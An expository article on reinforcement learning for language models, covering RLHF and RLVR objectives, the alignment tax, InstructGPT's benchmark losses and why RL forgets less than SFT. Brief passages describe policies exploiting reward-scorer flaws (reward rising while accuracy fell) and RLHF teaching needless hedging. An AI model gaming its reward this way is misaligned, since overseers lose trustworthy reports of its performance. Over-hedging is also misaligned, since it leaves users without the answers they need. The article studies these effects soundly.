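# What reinforcement learning costs a language model: output quality, the alignment tax and inconsistency

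## What reinforcement learning does to a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it tries and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, once the models can already write fluent text. Much of chat assistants' ability to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and work through long mathematics problems comes from RL. But RL can also make a model give vaguer answers than its users want, score lower on tasks it used to handle, or behave differently when the same question is reworded. The capability a model loses because developers trained it to behave as intended is known as the alignment tax.

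### From text prediction to an assistant

Language models are first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that it assigns a high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities. Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has been trained only to continue documents.

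Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

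The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them by predicting the next token, as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, which the team used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

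SFT trains a model to imitate one token at a time, but people judge an answer as a whole. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) therefore describes SFT as only an indirect route to qualities of the entire response, such as helpfulness. RL optimises the entire response directly. It treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and repeats a short cycle. The policy writes one or more answers to a prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that answers with better than expected rewards become more probable and the others less so, and the updated policy writes the next batch. The model learns from its own answers, so nobody has to supply example answers at this stage.

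The cycle can change a model a great deal with little computation. Ouyang and colleagues report using 60 petaflop/s-days for the RL stage of their largest model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Their labellers preferred the model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, though this reflects both SFT and RL. Lambert estimates that post-training took about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, an early open reasoning model, and expects post-training's share to keep growing.

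### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a neural network called the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers. The reward model then learned to assign scores whose differences predict the labellers' choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred.

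This kind of reward is a noisy estimate of what a particular group of people liked. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers outside their training group.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. Lambert and his co-workers coined the term in late 2024 in their work on Tülu 3. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing RLVR over RLHF because every prompt in the training set allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the learning signal. Few requests for advice or short stories allow such a check. A programmed reward can also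 fail to track accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small-scale RLVR, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

The choice of reward is separate from the choice of algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, clips each update so that a single step gains nothing from changing a token's probability too far. It also trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and instead samples several answers to the same question, then compares each answer's reward with their average.

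*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it with a learned reward model, although GRPO has since become common in RLVR. With 64 sampled answers per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The model also improved on Chinese mathematics benchmarks that were absent from the RL data, so training on a narrow set of questions can help as well as harm performance outside that set.

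### The objective and its optimum

A policy that chases reward alone may drift into text that exploits flaws in the scorer, at the extreme into what Srivastava and Aggarwal call incoherent gibberish. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy from which RL starts:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference.

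The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The policy π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*, which proves that π* is optimal.

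Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The good one has reference probability 0.2 and reward 1, and the bad one has reference probability 0.8 and reward 0. At β = 1, the good answer's weight is 0.2 × exp(1), or 0.544, and the bad answer's weight stays at 0.8. Dividing by their sum gives the good answer a probability of about 0.40. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), or 54.6, and the good answer's probability is about 0.93.

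| | Probability of the good answer (also the average reward) | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

β controls both how much reward the policy gains and how far it moves from its starting point. Cutting β to a quarter of its value more than doubles the average reward and raises the divergence nearly twelvefold. A very large β leaves the policy where it started.

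The formula works the same way whether or not the reward is right. If the scorer mistakenly gives its point to the bad answer, that answer's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.92 at β = 1 and to more than 0.99 at β = 0.25. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the point formally. The KL penalty limits how far the probability of a reward-exploiting answer can move from its starting value, but the penalty is the same whichever answers are correct. It delays over-optimisation, the point in training after which quality falls as the reward rises, but does not protect against a habit that the reference model already has.

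Some developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets β to zero for simplicity, in line with several other papers from that year, and *AgentMath* (2025) omits the term to encourage exploration. The formula then no longer determines the result, because any mixture of top-scoring responses is equally good. The result depends instead on the starting model, the update rule and the length of training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the usual reasons for keeping the penalty: steadier updates, less drift and better preservation of general abilities.

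*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence on the first of these. GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were rare, and its error rose during training. However, those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty tied each one to a recent snapshot of itself because there was no separate reference model. The result is evidence about stability but doesn't show whether a penalty preserves older skills.

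Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the same formula. Solving it for the reward expresses r in terms of the ratio of π to π_ref, so a developer can fit the policy directly to a stored set of human comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO pursues the RLHF objective without a separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training. It is RL only in a loose sense, and findings about RL that depend on the model learning from its own newly generated answers may not apply to it.

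### Three different complaints

People who say that RL made a model worse may mean that its answers are poor, that it has lost an ability, or that it is inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues recorded an early case of each.

In the example of poor output quality, InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the factors involved and gave possible outcomes ranging from a crack to obliteration. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely just explode. They suspected that the hedging came from their labelling instructions, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The reward model probably learned to favour hedging, and RL amplified it. GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that pumpkins are strong magnets. The complaint is therefore that InstructGPT's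 answer fell short of what the user needed, since RL had evidently not spoiled a good one.

After RL on customers' prompts, the model scored below GPT-3 on public benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and translating French to English. When the researchers raised β to hold the model closer to its starting point, the reward dropped significantly and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. One plausible reason is that the objective averages both of its terms over the training prompts, so it doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model handles other text, such as the French passages in the translation test.

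InstructGPT was inconsistent in languages other than English. It could write a story in French on request, but it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was English. The researchers did not count how often the switch happened. InstructGPT was still more capable in other languages than GPT-3, which rarely followed such instructions at all.

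Each complaint requires a different comparison. Judging quality means comparing an answer with what the user wanted. Showing that a model has lost capability means testing it and the earlier model on the same task in the same way. Measuring inconsistency requires several answers from one model, but it doesn't require knowing which of them is correct. The faults also occur separately. A model could be consistent and still give the pumpkin reply word for word every time, and a model that solves a problem on half its attempts is unreliable but has the ability to solve it.

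One change in training can nevertheless produce all three. Probabilities sum to 1, so making one kind of answer more likely makes the others less likely overall. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others. Suppose the reward favours hedging. The model then gives a poor answer to the pumpkin question. On a reading test that accepts only one exact phrase, it loses marks for hedging even when it would have found the phrase, and the result looks like lost capability. The benchmark score alone could not distinguish this from a real decline in reading ability. Someone would have to read the answers or retest the model in a format that leaves no room to hedge. If the model hedges under one wording of a question and not under another, users will also see inconsistency.

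## How the alignment tax is defined and measured

The term alignment tax comes from an argument about incentives. If an aligned AI system costs more to build than an unaligned one, or works less well, competing companies have a reason to choose the unaligned one. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, the published version of a 2019 conference talk, described the tax as the cost of insisting on systems aligned with human values. The EA Forum, a discussion site, credits him with two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to pay the tax, either by persuading them or by helping them coordinate so that they all pay it. The other is to lower the tax by making algorithms easier to align. markovial and Dakara describe the extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum, a system loses all its performance when it is aligned, which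 makes alignment functionally impossible.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied the term to language models and measured it. They put a 4,600-word prompt, containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, in front of ordinary test questions and checked whether the scores changed. Their models ranged from about 10 million to 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The prompt typically lowered the small models' scores on coding and language tests, presumably by confusing them, and left the large models' scores roughly unchanged. The experiment involved no RL and did not change the weights, so it shows that an alignment measure can lower a model's score without removing the ability behind it.

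### Performance, effort and delay

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, divides the cost of alignment into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax is a fall in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computation and payments to labellers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

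Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. InstructGPT's largest RL run used only 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, so most of the money probably went to staff, labelling and experiments. The process took OpenAI about nine months the first time and about three once it could reuse data and code. Leike expects the time saving to be temporary, because people will struggle to judge the work of more capable models and developers will need new methods to train them.

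He considers performance taxes the most sensitive kind in a competitive market, because customers can switch models so easily that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. To express the tax in money, he suggests measuring how much extra computation the aligned model needs at answer time to match the original model's score. Suppose the original model solves 75% of a set of problems, and the aligned model has a 50% chance of solving each problem per attempt. With two attempts and a reliable way to pick out a correct answer, the aligned model also solves 1 − 0.5² = 75%. It needs twice the computation to do so, a tax of 100%.

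In Leike's other example, a model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and he gives the tax as 40%. That counts all four attempts as extra. Counting only the three beyond the first, as in the two-attempt case, gives 30%. The conversion also fails if a model has lost an ability completely, because no number of attempts will bring the score back.

### The choice of baseline

Most research on language models measures the performance tax as a difference between two benchmark scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as follows:

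tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's weights before and after alignment training, and Φ is the score on a set of general tests. The tax is positive if alignment training lowered the score and negative if it raised the score.

Suppose a base model scores 62, falls to 58 after SFT and recovers to 59 after RL. The tax is 3 points against the base model and minus 1 against the SFT model, and both figures are correct. Someone choosing between the base model and the finished assistant needs the 3-point figure. Someone who wants to know the effect of RL needs the comparison with the SFT model, because the 3-point figure also includes the 4 points lost during SFT.

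The baseline in a paper's formula may also differ from the one in its experiments. Sun and colleagues define θ_pre as a pretrained model but start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which their developers had already trained as assistants. Their figures therefore measure the effect of further safety training, which used SFT and DPO but no RL, and exclude any loss or gain from the original assistant training. On IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the Llama model scored 67.3% at the start, 57.1% after SFT on safety data and 43.3% after subsequent DPO. The tax after both stages is 24 points relative to the starting model and about 14 relative to the SFT model.

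Averages can also hide losses on individual tests. In the same Llama run, the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 4 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 2. The paper reports an average gain of about 20% for the run because it combines general tests with safety tests, on which the model improved a great deal. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

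### Why scores move without a change in ability

A benchmark score estimates a model's true success rate from a limited number of questions. If that rate is p, the score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2.2 points for a rate of 60% and 500 questions. When two models answer separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 3.1 points, so a measured tax of 3 points could easily occur when the true tax is zero.

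Giving both models the same questions reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to that difference. If this happens on 10% of the 500 questions, the standard error drops to about 1.4 points. Using more questions also reduces it. HellaSwag has 10,042, and even separate samples of that size would lower the standard error to 0.7 points at this level of accuracy.

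This calculation accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Training again with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model, and measuring that variation requires more than one run. Testing many abilities at once also creates false positives. Someone checking twenty benchmarks at the usual 5% significance level should expect one apparent change even if alignment training changed nothing.

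Losses are hard to see on very ease or very hard tests. GPT-3 and the version trained with PPO both scored 94.4% on SST, in which a model classifies snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. A model could lose much of its subtlety and still pass a test this easy. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered only 3.3% correctly before Sun and colleagues' safety SFT and 0.8% afterwards. The tax is just 2.5 points, even though the number of correct answers fell by about three-quarters.

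The prompt affects how a base model compares with an assistant. A base model given only a question may continue with more questions, but a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) show it what to produce. An assistant has already learned to respond to a bare question. A test without examples (zero-shot) can therefore make alignment training look like a gain in ability when the base model only needed to be shown what to produce.

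Ouyang and colleagues measured this effect on human judgements. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. With the better prompt, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 71% of the time, down from 85%.

### What InstructGPT lost and gained

Later papers usually cite InstructGPT when they introduce the alignment tax, and the appendix of its paper contains enough scores to apply these checks. The table below compares GPT-3 with two models that Ouyang and colleagues trained from it, all with 175 billion parameters. They trained one with ordinary PPO and the other with PPO mixed with pretraining text. They added the pretraining text to remedy the losses, and the resulting model became the standard InstructGPT. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, and BLEU measures a similar overlap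 for translations.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (F1) | few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| | zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| | zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
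| | zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| | zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Ordinary PPO lowered every score in the table, by as much as 21 points on SQuAD. These losses are too large for noise to explain on tests with thousands of questions. It is less clear how much of them was lost ability, because the researchers cut off each written answer at the first line break, so an assistant that began with an introduction could lose marks that a terse model would keep.

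The few-shot results partly fit this explanation. After PPO, GPT-3 scored 7 to 18 points lower on all five tests that required it to write a short answer or a translation (the three above, a conversational reading test and a test of what pronouns refer to). On the three tests that the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, its score fell 3 points on one, stayed level on another and rose 10 points on the third. But the tests also differ in subject and difficulty, and summarisation scores rose even though summarisation requires longer writing.

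The baseline problem appears here too. A model trained only with SFT scored 15.8 on DROP without examples in the prompt, so SFT could have caused most of that loss. With examples it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3, which suggests that RL caused the few-shot loss. Neither comparison is exact, because RL did not start from that model, which had gone through the example answers 16 times. It started from a checkpoint that had gone through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The results table has no scores for that checkpoint, so readers can't calculate from it how much of the loss RL alone caused.

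Although these scores fell, labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The mismatch arose partly because the benchmarks resembled few of the requests customers made. About 18% of those requests were for classification and question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

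### The repair with pretraining text

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the RL objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

In the new term, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ is the weight. The term raises the objective when the model assigns a higher probability to z, so the model keeps training on text prediction while it learns the new behaviour. The team used eight pretraining passages for every RL answer and set γ to 27.8. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, γ values of 20 or more reversed the declines in SQuAD and DROP scores. Scores from the reward model fell somewhat, but human ratings barely depended on the exact value of γ.

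A larger KL penalty, the simpler remedy, failed even when the researchers raised β to 2.0, 100 times its usual value, again on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Using GPT-3 as the reference model made little difference. Unlike the penalty, the pretraining term covers text far beyond the training prompts. The researchers concluded that the pretraining data was critical to keeping the model's earlier abilities.

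Ouyang and colleagues list DROP, SQuAD and translation as tests on which the repaired model still trailed GPT-3. In the table above, however, its SQuAD score has fully recovered when the prompt includes examples, and is 4 points behind without them. On DROP, the remaining tax is 2 points with examples and 12 without.

The repair also had side effects. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the PPO model's answers in the basic question format were both true and informative 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the repaired model and 25% for GPT-3. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, with pretraining text included, its scores on SQuAD and DROP began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

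### Comparing methods on a Pareto front

A single tax figure is a poor way to compare two methods, because β, γ and the length of training all change the result. A method may show a low tax only because it barely changed the model. For instance, Sun and colleagues mixed general data into DPO safety training for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. This kept the SimpleQA score at 3.3%, while plain DPO cut it to 1.6%. But the score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose only from 44.8 to 46.9, while plain DPO raised it to 63.6.

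Researchers therefore often plot capability against alignment and look for the Pareto front, the set of models for which neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each. Forgetting, F, is the average score on general benchmarks before training minus the average score after it. Alignment gain, R, is the increase in the share of unseen answer pairs for which the model gives the answer people preferred a higher probability than the other answer.

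They sorted their preference data by how strongly the starting model already favoured one answer in each pair, then ran DPO on each group separately. They treated a stronger preference in either direction as a higher risk of forgetting. These are the results for four of the groups, in points, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Risk group | Forgetting F | Alignment gain R | R − F | R − 2F |
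|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 3.09 | 2.72 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 3.50 | 2.98 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 2.49 | 1.65 |

The fourth group is not on the front, because the lowest-risk group achieved the same gain with about a tenth of the forgetting. Among the other three, more gain comes with more forgetting. Kim and colleagues aim to maximise R − F, which favours the third group, but a developer who cared twice as much about lost capability would choose the lowest-risk group. A developer can use the front to rule out a bad option without deciding how many points of capability a point of alignment is worth. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise, so a model that looks dominated in one run might not be in the next.

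### Whether larger models pay less

Askell and colleagues found that an alignment prompt hurt the performance of small models but not large ones. Bai and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, reported a similar pattern for RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After RLHF, their small models did worse on a wide range of tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot language tests and did as well as before on few-shot ones. Since the gain disappeared when the prompt included examples, RLHF may have taught the large models to recognize a task without examples, without improving their underlying ability.

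InstructGPT does not fit the pattern, because its largest model lost the most on both SQuAD and translation. Without the pretraining mix, few-shot scores on SQuAD fell by 11 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 6-billion model and 18 for the 175-billion model. Translation scores fell by 10, 6 and 13 BLEU points. These results do not isolate the effect of size, because all three models learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and the two companies used different data and settings. They do show that a large model can have a heavy alignment tax if its developers take no steps to prevent it.

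OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares how GPT-4, a stronger model, scored on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams before and after post-training. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, although the same training made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. The averages can hide gains and losses on individual exams, and multiple-choice questions do not measure any effect on written answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF must cause a broad loss of knowledge.

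### The tax in models of 2025 and 2026

Laboratories usually publish scores only for the finished versions of their strongest models, which leaves outsiders without a baseline. Open releases can fill part of this gap. For example, the Allen Institute for AI released separate versions of its Olmo 3 reasoning models from the end of the SFT, DPO and RL stages, so anyone can run the same test on each.

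Small open models also allow direct comparisons of training methods. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms on versions of one preference dataset. The algorithms were PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO. SimPO resembles DPO but needs no reference model, KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT. They scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that another language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, grades out of 10.

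| Model | Start | PPO | GRPO | DPO | SimPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.69 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.23 | 6.36 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 6.31 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.37 | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 7.28 | 5.41 |

The two RL methods, PPO and GRPO, changed the average by at most 0.15 points in either direction, and no method except ORPO changed it by more than 0.3. Each average comes from 80 graded turns. If grades typically vary by about 2 points from turn to turn, an average has a standard error of 0.22, and most of these changes are too small to distinguish from zero. ORPO lowered Llama's average from 6.33 to 2.12, far more than this variation would explain. Yet it barely lowered SmolLM3's average, so the alignment tax depended on the combination of algorithm and model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the scores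 alone are not enough to identify what went wrong.

Scores for individual skills changed more than the averages did. PPO raised SmolLM3's reasoning score from 5.35 to 6.35 and lowered its coding score from 4.75 to 3.75. Each category covers only a fraction of the 80 turns, so changes this large could be due to chance, but a real loss in coding would have been just as hard to see in the overall score.

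These results probably understate the losses that heavier training can cause. The starting models were already assistants, so the comparison leaves out the losses from turning a base model into an assistant. Sinha and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which limits how far a model can change. And MT-Bench tests the kind of conversational answer that preference training is meant to improve, whereas InstructGPT's largest losses were in reading comprehension and translation.

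## Why training for one thing loses another

A language model uses many of the same weights for different skills, such as solving equations and translating French, so an update that improves one skill can damage another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and had described it in much smaller neural networks by 1989.

Even a model with only two weights can lose an old skill when it is trained on a new task. Suppose w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The old skill works when w₁ = 1, and the new task works when w₁ + w₂ = 3. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect the sum equally, so both rise by 1, and training stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The new task now works, but the old skill fails because w₁ is no longer 1. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have satisfied both, but training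 did not favor that solution because the error on the new task depends only on the sum.

RL has the same gap, because its reward and KL penalty apply only to the training prompts and not to skills that those prompts never exercise. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a limit on the damage:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

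B is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward on the old task, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. D is the average KL divergence per token between the old model and the new one, measured on the old model's answers to the old task's prompts. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a D of 0.0002, the loss can't exceed 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The usual penalty controls the divergence on the new task's prompts, so it keeps D small only if the two sets of prompts are alike.

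### RL's Razor

Although RL and SFT both update shared weights using a limited set of prompts, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL caused much less forgetting than SFT. The researchers trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained some copies with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, and others with SFT on the same prompts. For SFT, they collected correct worked answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry.

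They measured forgetting on six benchmarks of earlier skills: HellaSwag, MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HumanEval (writing short programs). A model that learns more of the new task might forget more for that reason alone, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the Pareto fronts of the two methods.

At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier skills. Their benchmark scores barely changed as they learned it, whereas SFT's gains came with substantial losses, most sharply in mathematics. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers. Greater size didn't remove SFT's trade-off, which affected models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the chemistry questions.

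Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. Large models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so they trained a small network to label handwritten digits and classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any label of the right parity as correct, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting by the drop in the network's accuracy on clothing.

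The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. Across roughly 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. R² was only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved, and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activity. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71, a weaker fit that the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

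To test whether a smaller divergence causes less forgetting or is only correlated with it, the researchers changed the SFT data. In the toy task they could calculate "oracle" labels, which make every answer correct while changing the network as little as possible. The network forgot less after SFT on these labels than after RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. In this setting, RL's advantage came from the answers it taught the network to give, and SFT could reproduce that advantage with the right data. Nobody can calculate oracle answers in the same way for an open-ended language task, and the researchers did not test any on their language models.

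### How a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose the starting network, shown a picture of a 4, gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. RL samples labels from this distribution and rewards the even ones. If training removes the odd labels and scales up the rest equally, each even digit ends at 0.2. The new distribution's KL divergence from the old one is log 2, or 0.69. Now suppose SFT uses data that labels every even digit 0. The network must raise the probability of that label from 0.1 to 1, which gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. Both networks get the parity right every time, but the second network's divergence from the starting network is more than three times as large.

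The same calculation works for any task with right and wrong answers. If the starting model is correct with probability p, the nearest policy that is always correct keeps the right answers in their original proportions, and its divergence from the starting model is −log p. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, converge to the nearest always-correct policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes a 0-or-1 reward and a mathematical condition on the set of possible policies. Neural networks generally don't meet that condition, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a particular run will follow it.

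The proof also helps explain how RL can stay near its starting point without a KL penalty. Every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, but RL can only reinforce answers that the model samples, and those are mostly answers that were already likely. This also makes learning slower. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, researchers taught image-and-text models to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task they considered absent from the pretraining data. Models trained with SFT learned the task quickly but forgot a great deal, while those trained with RL learned it slowly and kept their earlier knowledge.

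*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) describes a condition under which RL's advantage over SFT in retaining old knowledge would reverse. The paper simulated a policy as one or two bell curves, with the first starting on old knowledge, and trained it on a new task. With only one curve, the RL-style objective lost slightly more overlap with the old knowledge than the SFT-style one, 0.70 against 0.64. With a second curve available for the new task, the RL-style objective moved that curve and left the first mostly in place, while the SFT-style objective shifted probability away from the first and lost 0.12 of overlap.

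In a related result, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training (2026)* proves that when old and new behaviour are well separated, the RL-style objective puts exponentially small pressure on the old behaviour. Both results suggest that RL protects a skill less well when the new task calls for different behaviour on similar prompts. But they rely on simulated curves and idealised distributions, so they can't establish how often this happens in a language model.

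### The rival explanation: learning from wrong answers

Unlike SFT, RL also lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising the probability of right ones. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason RL causes less forgetting. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods.

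| Method | Source of the answers | Trains on wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model itself | yes | little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model itself | no | similar to GRPO |
| SimPO | other models | yes | similar to SFT |
| SFT | other models | no | substantial |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current policy and trains only on the correct answers. It retained old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO still lost them even with wrong answers from another model added to its training. This is good evidence against the idea that training on wrong answers is what preserves old skills, though it comes from one task and one small model.

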